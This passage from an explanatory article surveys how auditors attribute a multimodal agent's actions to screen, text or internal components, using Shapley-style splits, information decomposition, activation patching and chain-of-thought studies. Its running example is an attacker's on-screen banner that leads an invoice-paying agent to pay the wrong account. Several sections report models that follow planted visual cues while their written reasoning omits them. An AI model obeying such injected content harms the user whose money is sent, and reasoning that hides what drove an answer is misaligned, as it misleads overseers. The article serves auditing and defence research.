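A 60% image share isn't suspicious in itself, so Hasić and colleagues compare each decision with the model's usual behaviour. They compute the signed image, text and joint terms for a set of reference inputs. They then measure how far a new decision is from its 25th-nearest neighbour in that set, and send the most unusual decisions to a human reviewer.

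The paper's opening example is a medical model that diagnosed pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, although the accompanying report ruled it out. The image share was 86.8%, which was unusual for that model. Editing a tube-related detail out of the X-ray changed the diagnosis and returned the shares to normal. The edit is more useful than the percentage here because it gives the reviewer something specific to examine.

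The comparison works only if the fault changes the balance between modalities. Hasić and colleagues warn that common shortcuts can look typical and that legitimate inputs can look unusual. An agent that pays invoices always takes the account number from the image, so a payment to the attacker could have the same profile as a legitimate one.

They also tested classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. A computer-use agent can click anywhere, so an auditor would first have to decide which alternative actions to score, such as "Update" and "Keep".

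*Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2024) introduced InterSHAP, an older method that produces the same kind of split. It computes the ordinary Shapley values and subtracts the interaction from them. With the four scores above, it also gives 60%, 20% and 20%. On small models built to depend on one modality, both methods identified that modality every time. But InterSHAP hides a modality instead of searching for a realistic edit, so it can't show the auditor which change would have reversed the decision. Its advantage is that it extends easily to three or more modalities.

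InterSHAP has a global version, which scores a whole dataset, and a local version, which scores a single example. An auditor needs the local version. The global version averages the interactions across examples before taking absolute values, so interactions of +1 in one example and −1 in another cancel out. It suits comparisons between models, and *MSCR* (2026) uses it to check whether a training method makes models combine audio and video more. Wenderoth and colleagues found the local version slightly less accurate, probably because errors from hiding a modality don't average out when only one example is scored.

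### What the replacement changes

Every number in these methods depends on what takes the place of the original. In the "Update" example, changing the replacement image affects only the two rows without the original image. The scores below are again invented:

| Replacement image | Neither original | Original text only | Image share | Text share | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same page without the banner | −2 | −1 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
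| Blurred page | −1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Blank screen | 0 | 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The blurred page still shows some kind of notice above the invoice. Together with a request that mentions changed details, this may be enough to make the agent lean towards "Update". The blank screen gives the agent no information about the page, and without the request it favours neither button. The agent and its action are the same in all three rows, but the image's share ranges from a third to well over half.

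Each row correctly measures a different effect. Comparing against the realistic page measures what the banner added to an otherwise normal screen, while comparing against the blank page measures the effect of having any screen at all. An auditor who suspects the banner needs the comparison with the realistic page.

Blank replacements can also create interactions that aren't there in normal use. Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, studied models that predict how long brain-cancer patients will survive from tissue images and gene activity. In one model, interaction made up 3.0% of the total when they replaced a missing input with the dataset's average, 3.5% when they used another patient's data, and 12.1% when they used zeros. They attribute the higher figure to zeros being unlike anything the model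 normally receives. The same concern applies to the black patches in MM-SHAP.

Rankings of the inputs are more stable than their percentage shares. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) calculated Shapley values for a simulated robot's two cameras, its sense of its own position and its written instruction. They replaced the camera images with an average image, plain grey, a blur or random noise. The contributions changed in size, but their rankings correlated at 0.73 to 0.82 between replacements. They advise readers to rely on the rankings.

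A realistic replacement may not be the right one, however. Hasić and colleagues look for small edits that flip the decision, and such an edit might change the invoice but not the banner. Their search also guides text edits more directly than image edits, and they acknowledge that this can affect the result. Using the method on screenshots would require an image generator that produces believable web pages with legible text. If the auditor already suspects the banner, reloading the page without it is simpler.

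The shares also depend on the scale of the score. If the four scores in the original example are probabilities instead of log-odds, the shares become 73% image, 18% text and 9% interaction. Much of the interaction disappears, although the model's behaviour is identical. Swift and colleagues chose a logarithmic risk scale for a similar reason, since effects multiply on the ordinary scale and this alone produces interactions.

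### Information over a whole dataset

Partial information decomposition divides up something broader than one decision. It starts from mutual information, the average amount by which knowing the image $X_1$ and the text $X_2$ reduces uncertainty about the answer $Y$, and splits it into four parts that are never negative:

$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

Redundant information $R$ is available from either input. Unique information is available only from the image ($U_1$) or only from the text ($U_2$). Synergistic information $S$ appears only when both are present. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) illustrates redundancy with someone who smiles while telling an obviously funny joke, and synergy with sarcasm, where the words and the expression disagree. A simpler case of synergy is a lamp that lights when exactly one of two switches is on. If the switches are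 set at random, the position of one gives no information about whether the lamp is lit, but the two positions together determine it.

To calculate $S$, researchers consider every joint distribution that preserves how the image alone relates to the answer and how the text alone relates to it. They find the one in which the two inputs together carry the least information about the answer. Synergy is the amount by which the real joint information exceeds that minimum:

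$$S = I(X_1, X_2; Y) - \min_{Q} I_Q(X_1, X_2; Y)$$

The distributions are far too complex to work out exactly, so neural networks estimate them.

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, applied this to 26 open models with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. To see how a model answers from text alone, they replaced the image's internal vectors with random noise of a typical size. To see how it answers from the image alone, they did the same to the text's vectors. Redundancy and image-unique information were small throughout. This is understandable, because a model can learn little from an image about which option to choose unless it can also read the question.

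Most of the variation was in the balance between synergy and text-unique information. Synergy was high on a test of general visual reasoning and on one of whether models report objects that aren't in the picture. It was lower on medical images and on questions about relations between objects, where the models relied more on what they could infer from the text. The balance was also fairly stable within model families. The Qwen-VL and InternVL models combined the inputs more, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian relied more on the text.

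Xiu and colleagues checked the measure by removing the images. On the two high-synergy tests, models with more synergy lost more accuracy, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.74. On the other two tests, the correlations were only 0.46 and 0.40. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports broadly the same patterns in 20 models on six benchmarks.

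Fang and colleagues also studied models that take video and sound, and treated the written question as fixed context instead of another source of information. On questions meant to require both sight and hearing, the most accurate of their three models got 1.42 units of information from video alone, 0.65 from sound alone and only 0.32 from combining the two. This set-up suits agents well because the user's request normally determines what the agent should look for, and the screen supplies the evidence.

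In *How Vision Becomes Language*, Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) report that text-unique information makes up about 82% of the total at the last layer of two LLaVA models, which seems to contradict the other results. Synergy is between 2.5% and 11% in their task-by-task results for one of these models, although they give a figure below 2% in the abstract. The 82% describes where information is stored near the end of the computation, and does not mean that the image contributed only the remaining 18%. Wu and colleagues measured the models' internal vectors at the positions of the question's words, and by the last layer those vectors may contain much that came from the image. They interpret the result this way too, as visual evidence translated into the model's language representation. They also measured information about the correct answer, whereas Xiu and colleagues used the model's own answer.

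None of these figures can explain one payment, because mutual information is an average over many examples and a single action has no distribution to decompose. Fang and colleagues calculate scores for individual examples, but they use them only to rank training data, and they call a proper theory for single examples an open problem. An example's score depends on which other examples are in the same batch, so they average each score over 50 random batches.

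The input a model usually relies on most is not a good guide to what drove a particular step. Kim and Park found that the most important input changed between phases in 25 of 30 robot tasks. In one group of tasks, the written instruction mattered most at the start, and the wrist camera and the robot's sense of position mattered more later. An auditor can use the decomposition to choose between models or to form a first guess about an action, but has to examine the action itself to learn what drove it.

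### When the answer is "both"

The main objection to these methods is that a decision with a large joint share can't be attributed to a single modality. If 20% of a decision belongs to the image and text jointly, the auditor can't assign that part to either one. If the joint share were 80%, the separate image and text shares would be almost irrelevant.

How often this matters depends on the model. *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (2020) recommended comparing a model with an additive version of itself, in which image and text contribute separately, to see whether interactions improve its predictions. In the brain-cancer models of Swift and colleagues, interaction accounted for only 3% to 5% of the total, even in a design that multiplies the two inputs together. In a commercial vision-language model that Hasić and colleagues tested on 47 skin-disease cases, it accounted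 for 28% to 38% on average, depending on the length of the written description. Agents are probably more like the skin-disease example, because a request such as "Pay this invoice" means little without the screen.

Supporters of these methods can reply that the interaction is itself a finding. In the "Update" example, it shows that the banner was more effective because of how the user worded the request. This suggests wording requests so that on-screen content doesn't determine whether the agent changes bank details. A near-zero contribution can also hide an interaction. *Lluna* (2026), a system that combines models for different modalities, includes a task in which subtitles contributed almost nothing on average (−0.007) but had positive interactions of about 0.029 with both sound and picture. Someone who looked only at the average might have dropped the subtitles.

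The sign of the interaction shows how the two inputs combine. Suppose one copy of the bold banner is in the screenshot and the other is in the accessibility tree, with the same probabilities as before. The image and text terms are each 3.78, and the interaction is −3.76 because the second copy adds almost nothing to the first. The auditor can infer from the negative sign that the inputs are substitutes. An instruction split between the two inputs would produce two small terms and a large positive interaction.

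Percentages based on absolute values hide the sign of the interaction. Image, text and interaction each get one third in both the two-copies example and the blank-screen example, although the interaction is negative in the first and positive in the second. The signed terms should therefore always accompany the shares.

Kim and Park observed substitution in practice. They looked at negatively interacting pairs of inputs from different phases of a robot's task. The later input raised the chance of success by an average of 0.025 when the earlier one was intact, and by 0.082 after they replaced the earlier one.

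When an action needed both the image and the text, "both" is the accurate answer, and splitting the interaction in half conceals that. But this answer is little help to an auditor who wants to assign blame, because the interaction looks the same whether an innocent request was combined with a malicious banner or with a genuine notice from the supplier.

### One screenshot, several sources

The image share has the same weakness. In the "Update" example, the 60% is for the whole screenshot, so it doesn't show how much is due to the attacker's banner rather than the invoice or the bank's own buttons.

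An auditor can instead treat the request, the invoice and the banner as three players. This takes eight combinations rather than four, and it gives an interaction for each pair and one for all three. The robot study does something similar by giving each camera its own score. That was easy because each camera sends a separate picture, whereas a screenshot is a single picture.

Software can propose how to divide an image into regions for scoring. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) describes PixelSHAP, a method that scores each object's pixels as a group instead of scoring individual patches. On a web page, the groups could be buttons, pictures and blocks of text.

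The number of combinations doubles with every extra piece, so long lists require sampling. Kim and Park divided a robot task with five phases and four inputs into 20 pieces, which have over a million combinations. They sampled 128 random orders, which takes 2,688 runs. In a constructed test where they could compute the exact values, rankings from this sample size correlated with the true ones at 0.89 or better.

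Grouping pixels by object doesn't separate them by source. A planted banner may copy the supplier's logo and colours, and an attacker who can edit the invoice can put the false account number in the same block of text as the genuine amount. In either case, the auditor needs information beyond the pixels to tell who supplied each part of the page.

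## The case for looking inside the model

Suppose an auditor reruns the invoice step without the attacker's banner, and the agent pays the account ending in 4471. The rerun shows that the banner affected the payment, but not whether the agent read 4471 on the invoice in the original run. The agent may have missed the real number, or it may have read both numbers and used the attacker's. A sharper screenshot might prevent the first error but wouldn't prevent the second.

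Some researchers in mechanistic interpretability think this limits every test that only changes inputs and watches outputs, including Shapley values and interaction terms. They study the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. They aim to find where in that computation the image favours a different answer from the text or from the model's memory, and then to intervene there.

### Attention is not influence

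The easiest internal measurement is an attention map. The model keeps one vector for every position in its input, meaning every image patch and every piece of text, and updates these vectors layer by layer. Components called attention heads move information between positions. At position $i$, a head adds

$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $W$ is a matrix the model learned in training, and the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to one. An attention map shows these weights as a heat map over the image. It is tempting to read the bright spots as the parts of the image that the model relied on.

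However, the weight is only one of the two factors in each term. If $x_j W$ is close to zero, a patch can get a large weight and still contribute almost nothing. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that this happens routinely. In models such as LLaVA-1.5, a few patches, mostly in the background, get high attention whatever word the model is processing. Performance barely changed when they blocked text tokens from attending to these patches, but it fell considerably when they blocked the same number of randomly chosen patches.

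Attention maps may still be useful for shortlisting image patches. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the patches that matter often have high attention weights, but so do many that don't matter. Tools that trace injected content through attention therefore need a separate check.

### Activation patching, step by step

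Activation patching tests influence directly. Take a photo of a banana that someone has recoloured blue. An experimenter asks what colour it is, and the model answers "yellow". The experimenter also needs a run that is as similar as possible but ends in "blue", perhaps the same photo with a more pointed question. The test then goes like this:

1. Run the model on both inputs and save the vectors at every layer and position.
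2. Rerun the input that produced "yellow", but at one layer and position, overwrite the vector with the one from the "blue" run.
3. Let the later layers compute as usual, and read off the new probability of "blue".
4. Repeat for other layers and positions, or for groups of positions, such as all the image patches.

Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, express the result as a recovery score:

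$$R = \frac{\tilde{P} - P}{P^{*} - P}$$

Here $P$ is the probability of "blue" in the failing run, $P^{*}$ its probability in the successful run, and $\tilde{P}$ its probability after the overwrite. With invented values of 0.20, 0.90 and 0.76, the recovery is 0.56/0.70, or 0.8, so the copied vector was enough to restore most of the probability lost in the failing run. To test whether the model needs a component, researchers use ablation, which usually means setting the component's output to zero.

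### Why the banana comes out yellow

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models on 493 images of recoloured objects in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*. The models favoured the colour in the image over the remembered one in 58% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers wanted to know what went wrong in the rest.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared each model's internal state for the recoloured object with its state for the ordinary one. These states differed by about as much when the model answered from memory as when it answered correctly. They also trained simple classifiers to read the colour from the model's states. A tenth of the way through the layers, the classifiers scored at least 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their confidence was almost the same whether the model went on to answer correctly or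 not. The researchers conclude that the models usually detect the changed colour but still answer from memory, so the failure occurs in arbitrating between the image and memory.

Their patching experiment ran in the opposite direction to the example above. They started with the blue banana, which the models usually call blue, and copied in states from a run on a yellow one. They did this at one layer per model, near the point where "blue" overtakes "yellow" if one decodes the model's unfinished state into a provisional answer. The figures show how often the answer flipped from the image's colour to the remembered one, in 100 images per model:

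| Model | All positions replaced | Image positions only | Text positions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 60% | 58% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 78% | 77% | 1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 68% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 82% | 57% | 0% |
| InternVL2 8B | 63% | 51% | 1% |
| InternVL2 26B | 72% | 72% | 2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 73% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 84% | 84% | 0% |

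Replacing only the last position, the standard method for text models, flipped 0% to 1% of answers. Replacing all positions is less informative than it looks, because the later layers then receive no information about the blue banana, and the effect is nearly the same as showing the model a yellow one. The main finding is the difference between image and text positions.

Qwen2-VL 7B is the exception. Replacing the image positions alone accounts for 57%, replacing the text positions alone for nothing, and replacing both for 82%. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the visual information in this model has moved into the text positions. If so, the problem of the two identical banners also occurs inside the model, because each set of positions can partly make up for changes to the other.

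The patching shows that the image positions carry the colour at the chosen layer. It doesn't show why a model calls a blue banana yellow, since most of these runs began with the right answer. The claim about arbitration rests mainly on the classifiers, and a classifier can pick up information that the model never uses. Nudging the internal states towards the image's colour raised accuracy by at most 3.8 percentage points.

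Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues provide better evidence of the gap between detecting and acting, in a setting closer to an agent's decisions. They showed models an image and asked whether a request was safe, such as "Can I cross now?" with a photo of a traffic light. Three open models judged 78 unsafe images to be safe. In 61 of those cases, the same model correctly answered a direct question about the hazard, such as whether the light was red. This evidence doesn't require a classifier, because the model identifies the hazard when asked directly.

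### Heads that decide between sight and memory

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, looked for the components that resolve such conflicts. They showed five models a photo of a strawberry recoloured blue and asked either what colour this strawberry is or what colour strawberries usually are. The second question was harder. The models answered it correctly more than 90% of the time with an ordinary photo but only 18% to 56% of the time with a recoloured one, because they tended to report the colour in the picture.

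Lietzow and colleagues kept the examples in which a model answered both questions correctly. They then patched one attention head at a time between the two runs, and afterwards silenced the heads with the strongest effect as a group:

| Model | Examples | Heads silenced | Memory answers flipped | Visual answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 73 | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 212 | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
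| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 80 | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 121 | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 177 | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Without these few heads, the models mostly report what is in the picture even when the question is about strawberries in general. They seem to answer from the image by default and to need extra components to answer from memory. This is compatible with the banana study, which asked about the picture and examined the minority of cases in which the models answered from memory anyway.

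The asymmetry may be somewhat exaggerated. The two runs use the same image but different questions, so the search favours heads that respond to the wording. When Lietzow and colleagues varied the image instead and silenced the heads they found that way, 1.8% to 40.6% of visual answers flipped. These rates are still well below those for memory answers, but in some models they are substantial. On a second set of odd images, such as a snowplough clearing sand, the original method flipped 38% to 59% of memory answers and 4% to 14% of visual ones, though with only 17 to 33 examples per model.

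In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the important heads attended less to the image when the question called for memory. In PaliGemma, they attended to the image about equally for both questions but took different information from it. An attention map would therefore reveal the switch between image and memory in only some models.

Removing one head at a time can be as misleading as removing one banner at a time. In PaliGemma 3B, removing a single head flipped 59% of the memory answers. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, removing any single head flipped no more than 9.4%, although removing the whole group flipped 68.4%.

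### Heads that follow a false premise

For an agent, a conflict between the picture and the written prompt is more relevant than one with the model's memory. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, gave five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters questions with a false premise, such as a question that mentions a dog when the picture shows a cat. Each question had a neutral counterpart about the same image. They copied one head's output from the neutral run into the misleading one and measured

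$$\mathcal{L} = \log p(\text{false answer}) - \log p(\text{true answer})$$

A head is called a driving head if the copy lowers $\mathcal{L}$, which means the head was pushing the model towards the false premise, and a resisting head if the copy raises $\mathcal{L}$. The heads were identified using 256 examples. Driving heads had about 1.5 times as much total effect as resisting heads, and their effect was spread more evenly across heads. The top five driving heads accounted for 14% of the driving effect on average, while the top five resisting heads accounted for 27% of the resisting effect.

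On 500 held-out examples, silencing driving heads made the models follow the false premise less often, silencing resisting heads made them follow it more often, and silencing random heads changed little. In the main test on objects, silencing driving heads reduced the rate of false answers from 28.8% to 22.5% in Qwen2.5-VL and from 30.5% to 25.9% in Qwen3-VL. The drops were larger in LLaVA-NeXT (44.4% to 22.4%), InternVL3 (69.0% to 42.9%) and LLaVA (86.4% to 66.1%). About two thirds of LLaVA's answers still followed the false premise, so these heads are only part of the cause.

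A classifier that uses only the resisting heads could also detect whether a question conflicted with the image, scoring 0.89 to 0.95 on the same scale as above. A developer might use such a detector to mark steps in an agent's log where the screen and the text conflicted. But Jiang and colleagues treat the image as correct. The attacker's banner puts false content in the image itself, so heads that "resist" by favoring the image could help the attacker.

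### Robots that half follow their instructions

Patching also works on models that produce movements. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. In both, a vision-language model processes the camera images and the written instruction, and an action module turns the result into movement. They took 10,000 steps from recorded robot tasks, changed the instruction, and patched the action module's layers to see where the change took effect.

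Reversing a direction, such as changing "left" to "right", and deleting the instruction had the strongest effects. Synonyms and more general words, such as "fruit" for "apple", had little effect. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene also had little effect, which is more worrying. In GR00T, asking for an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym for the real one. The robot seems to rely partly on the scene to work out what to pick up.

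These results measure changes in the predicted movement relative to a recorded demonstration, not whether a robot then did the wrong thing. The recorded tasks also come from a small set of fixed scenes, which may make the instruction partly redundant. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about other robot tests in *Encoded but Not in Control*. If a robot could have guessed the task from the scene, its success doesn't prove that it followed the instruction.

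The noun in an instruction can matter a great deal when the scene contains more than one object the robot could reach for. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) used scenes with two objects and patched activations between runs that had different requests or had the objects swapped. In early layers, the activations at the noun's position determined which object the robot reached for, while later text positions carried the information about where to reach. The action module drew most heavily on one to three adjacent layers. Patching what it received from three adjacent layers shifted the planned movement about 70% of the way towards the other object in the models π0.5 and MolmoBot, and a little over 40% in MolmoAct2.

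The same paper tests that last finding by training MolmoBot with only 3 of its 36 connections between the vision-language model and the action module. This version succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated trials, compared with 46.9% for the original. In a separate comparison of models adapted to use a single connection, the model that kept the connection identified by patching had a success rate of 44.5%, compared with 17.8% for one that kept a connection from elsewhere.

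Exact patching requires a new run for every layer and position, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. Wulff and Cangelosi compared these estimates with exact patching. The correlation was 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5, and for reversed directions in π0.5 the estimates sometimes had the wrong sign. An auditor who used gradient estimates on an untested model could easily attribute the action to the wrong layer.

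### From one-word answers to agents

Most of these studies use questions with one-word answers. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) asked models to give the coordinates of objects in photos, which is the closest task in these studies to choosing where to click. The heads that mattered most for locating an object were largely different from those that mattered most for naming it. An agent's choice of button and its choice of the pixel to click might therefore need separate explanations.

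Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, tried the standard interpretability tools on an actual agent, though it reads web pages as text. Their agent, built on Qwen2.5 7B, took 2,071 actions on live websites, and 32.6% of these referred to page elements that didn't exist. The best of their edits to heads and layers fixed 8.9% of the errors and spoiled 2.4% of the valid actions. The errors seem to arise from many components at once.

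Adjusting the model's state along one direction worked much better, fixing 85% of the errors and spoiling 7% of the valid actions. But a minor change in how the prompt listed the available actions removed much of the benefit. A classifier could also predict the errors before the agent had written anything, with a score of 0.80. This is useful as a warning but doesn't identify their cause.

Aghzal and colleagues also struggled to find a fair comparison run. Two steps of an agent usually involve different pages and histories, so the positions don't line up. When they deleted the right option from the page to provoke an error, the agent erred only 38% of the time, and afterwards the two runs diverged. Repeated content was a problem here too, because in half of the valid steps the agent had used the same value before and could recover it from its history when the researchers corrupted the list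 of options.

The invoice case should be easier. An auditor can change the four digits in the banner and leave the rest of the page alone, so the two screenshots have the same size and layout. The auditor then only has to compare a single step, in which the agent chooses between two account numbers.

### States that never occur naturally

Patching mixes two runs into a state that the model might never reach by itself. An effect in that state shows what the model can do, which may not be what it did in the original run. Setting a head to zero or adding noise raises the same doubt. When Aghzal and colleagues amplified one layer tenfold, the agent wrote strings of zeros. Its natural mistakes were plausible, such as typing into a search box that the page didn't have.

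Closely matched pairs reduce this problem but don't remove it. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues edited only a small region of each image, typically under 3%. When they instead added random noise, a common alternative, the verdict changed in only 28 of 66 cases. MolmoBot's performance with three connections is even more reassuring, because the researchers tested that finding in complete tasks.

### Text positions can hold visual information

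Text positions can matter too, although the banana results might suggest otherwise. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues checked every layer instead of one and found that the edited part of the image carried the difference between safe and unsafe in early layers. The text after the image carried it in middle layers, and the last position carried it later.

Blocking attention between chosen positions confirmed this. When the last position could not attend to the image, at least 92% of the gap between the two verdicts remained. When the text positions after the image could not attend to it, only 24% to 56% remained. The text was identical in both runs, so any difference at its positions must have come from the image. An auditor who patched those positions would therefore be wrong to conclude that the text drove the decision.

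The banana study tested only one layer per model, which may explain why it found so little effect at text positions and at the last position. The two studies also used different models and questions. Either way, an auditor needs to compare two runs that differ in only one input, and should attribute the effect to that input rather than to the positions where it appears.

A patch's location in the image can also be a poor guide to the information it holds. *Where To Look?* (2026) studied CLIP, the image encoder in many vision-language models, and found almost no correlation (0.06) between a patch's causal effect and how much it overlapped the object. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found a closer link in complete models, where replacing the object's patches cut LLaVA 7B's success at locating it from 35% to 6%. Even so, patches that cover the invoice may hold some information about the banner,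 so patching a region of the screen doesn't cleanly isolate one source.

### What a developer can do that an outsider can't

All this work requires access to the model's internal states. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lets beginners do patching in a web browser, but only on models with public weights, so it doesn't help an outside auditor of a closed model.

An open stand-in model, like the one CausalArmor uses for its leave-one-out tests, is even less convincing as a guide to a closed model's internals. Qwen2.5-VL and PaliGemma give similar answers through different internal mechanisms, and the gradient shortcut works for one robot model but not another. A map of an open model's attention heads is therefore weak evidence about why a closed model made a particular payment.

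The developer of the closed model could rerun the step where the agent chose the account, using the same model version and the saved input. It could check whether the internal states contained 4471 as well as 9026, and patch in states from a run with altered digits to find where the attacker's number displaced the real one. While the agent works, the developer could also record a conflict detector's output instead of the internal states, most of which are too large to keep. An outsider can change the digits in the banner and see the payment change to match, but must rely on the developer to find out whether the agent had read the real account number and still used the attacker's.

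## The case for reading the model's written reasoning

An outside auditor of a closed model may still have a record of what happened between the screenshot and the payment, because many agents write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. Suppose that when the agent chose the account, it wrote, "The invoice gives an account ending in 4471, but the banner says the details have changed, so I'll use 9026." That sentence would answer most of the auditor's questions. It gives the banner as the reason for the choice, and it shows that the agent had read the real account number, a question that a rerun left open.

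The reasoning is also easy to obtain, because the agent has already written it and reading it takes no special access to the model. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers invest in monitoring this reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, alongside other safety methods. They say that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and is fragile, because developers' later decisions could make the reasoning less informative.

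How much an auditor can rely on the reasoning depends on how often it mentions the thing that actually changed the action.

### Planting a cue

To measure how often a model's written reasoning reports what influenced its answer, an experimenter can ask the model the same question twice, once with a cue pointing to the right answer and once with a cue pointing to a wrong one. If the answer changes with the cue, the cue influenced it. The experimenter then counts how often the reasoning mentions the cue as a factor.

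Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested whether models mention the cues that change their answers, using 100 questions about which of two objects in a photo was closer to the camera. Some cues were in the text, such as a written hint or asterisks around one option, and others were in the image, such as a printed hint or a thicker outline around one object. Most models almost never mentioned a cue that had changed their answer. Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, mentioned cues much more often, but even they mentioned image cues less than text cues and hardly ever mentioned the thicker outline.

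Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models mention a cue when it seems reasonable to rely on it. In their tests, every model acknowledged using the background to tell water birds from land birds in photos, but none acknowledged using gender to predict hair colour in photos of celebrities. If they are right, an agent might well mention a banner that looks like a notice from the supplier, but not the size or colour of a button that an attacker made more prominent.

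Some reasoning reveals a cue's influence without mentioning the cue. The model argues correctly towards one answer, then abruptly gives another. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest treating such reversals as a warning sign, though the reversals were less common with image cues.

### More mentions, no fewer errors

In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that mention a cue more often are also better at resisting it. They asked four open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters to name the colour of a polygon or of a recoloured object in a photo, or to compare images by style or similarity. The cues endorsed an option, either through a written hint in the text or through marks in the image. In one scene, Qwen2.5-VL correctly called an eight-sided shape purple, but when given either a misleading hint or misleading marks, it called the shape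 red and explained its answer without mentioning the cue.

The table covers only scenes that the model answered correctly without a cue. "Followed" means the model chose the wrong option that the cue pointed to, and "silent" means it did so without mentioning any cue.

| Task and model | Scenes | Followed, marks only | Silent, marks only | Followed, marks and hint | Silent, marks and hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
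| Polygons, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 50 | 44 | 40 | 49 | 6 |
| Polygons, Qwen3.5 9B | 48 | 8 | 2 | 24 | 0 |
| Polygons, InternVL3.5 8B | 33 | 31 | 4 | 33 | 0 |
| Polygons, Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 15 | 7 | 16 | 11 |
| Photos, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 68 | 19 | 19 | 57 | 49–50 |
| Photos, Qwen3.5 9B | 45 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Photos, InternVL3.5 8B | 41 | 12 | 12 | 27 | 14 |
| Photos, Gemma 3 4B | 26 | 8 | 7 | 24 | 23 |

When only the marks were present, models followed them 137 times and mentioned them in 46 of those cases. InternVL3.5's answers about polygons account for 27 of the 46, so the other models usually didn't mention the marks they followed.

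For Qwen2.5-VL on polygons, adding the hint cut silent errors from 40 to 6 but raised total errors from 44 to 49. Judging the two set-ups by how openly the model explained its answers would therefore favor the one with more errors. On photos, adding the hint increased both total and silent errors in all four models.

The explanations also mentioned the text cue more often. When Qwen2.5-VL saw both cues and got a polygon wrong, it mentioned the hint in 40 of 49 cases but the marks in only 8. Yet the marks had a strong influence when they appeared alone, misleading the model in 44 of the same 50 scenes. Part of the gap may exist because a written hint is easier to mention. Rahimiakbar and colleagues also can't tell whether the model failed to recognise the marks or recognised them and left them out.

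An explanation that mentions the marks doesn't prove that they influenced the answer. Of Qwen3.5's 48 polygon explanations, 32 mentioned the marks, but in 26 of those 32 cases the answer didn't follow them. Leaving the marks out of an explanation is equally unreliable as evidence that they had no influence. Of the 43 Qwen2.5-VL explanations that didn't mention the marks, 40 came with an answer that followed them.

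Commercial models varied as much as the open ones. With both cues present, GPT-6 Luna followed them on 19 of 22 questions about style or similarity and never mentioned them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them in 20 of 42 polygon scenes and mentioned them every time. These samples are too small to rank the companies, but an auditor can't assume that behavior seen in one model will appear in another.

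Asking models to disclose more didn't reliably reduce their errors. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested a prompt that asked models to state their visual evidence first and acknowledge any cues. Across 12 combinations of model and task, errors rose in seven, fell in three and stayed the same in two. In 40 polygon scenes, the prompt eliminated Qwen2.5-VL's 6 silent errors, but the model still got 39 scenes wrong. More disclosure is nonetheless useful for an audit, because the auditor wants to explain the error rather than prevent it.

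### Zooming in on the wrong place

Some models reason with images as well as words. They call a tool that enlarges part of the picture, then continue with the crop in view. A log of these crops looks like excellent evidence, because an auditor could see that the agent zoomed in on the invoice just before it chose an account.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested whether such crops affect the answer. They took two models trained to zoom, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, and replaced each crop with one from a different part of the picture. In a separate test, they left the crops alone and had another model introduce small mistakes into the written reasoning. The questions came from V* Bench and HR-Bench, which ask about small details in high-resolution images. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

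| Model | Benchmark | Written steps corrupted | Crops replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
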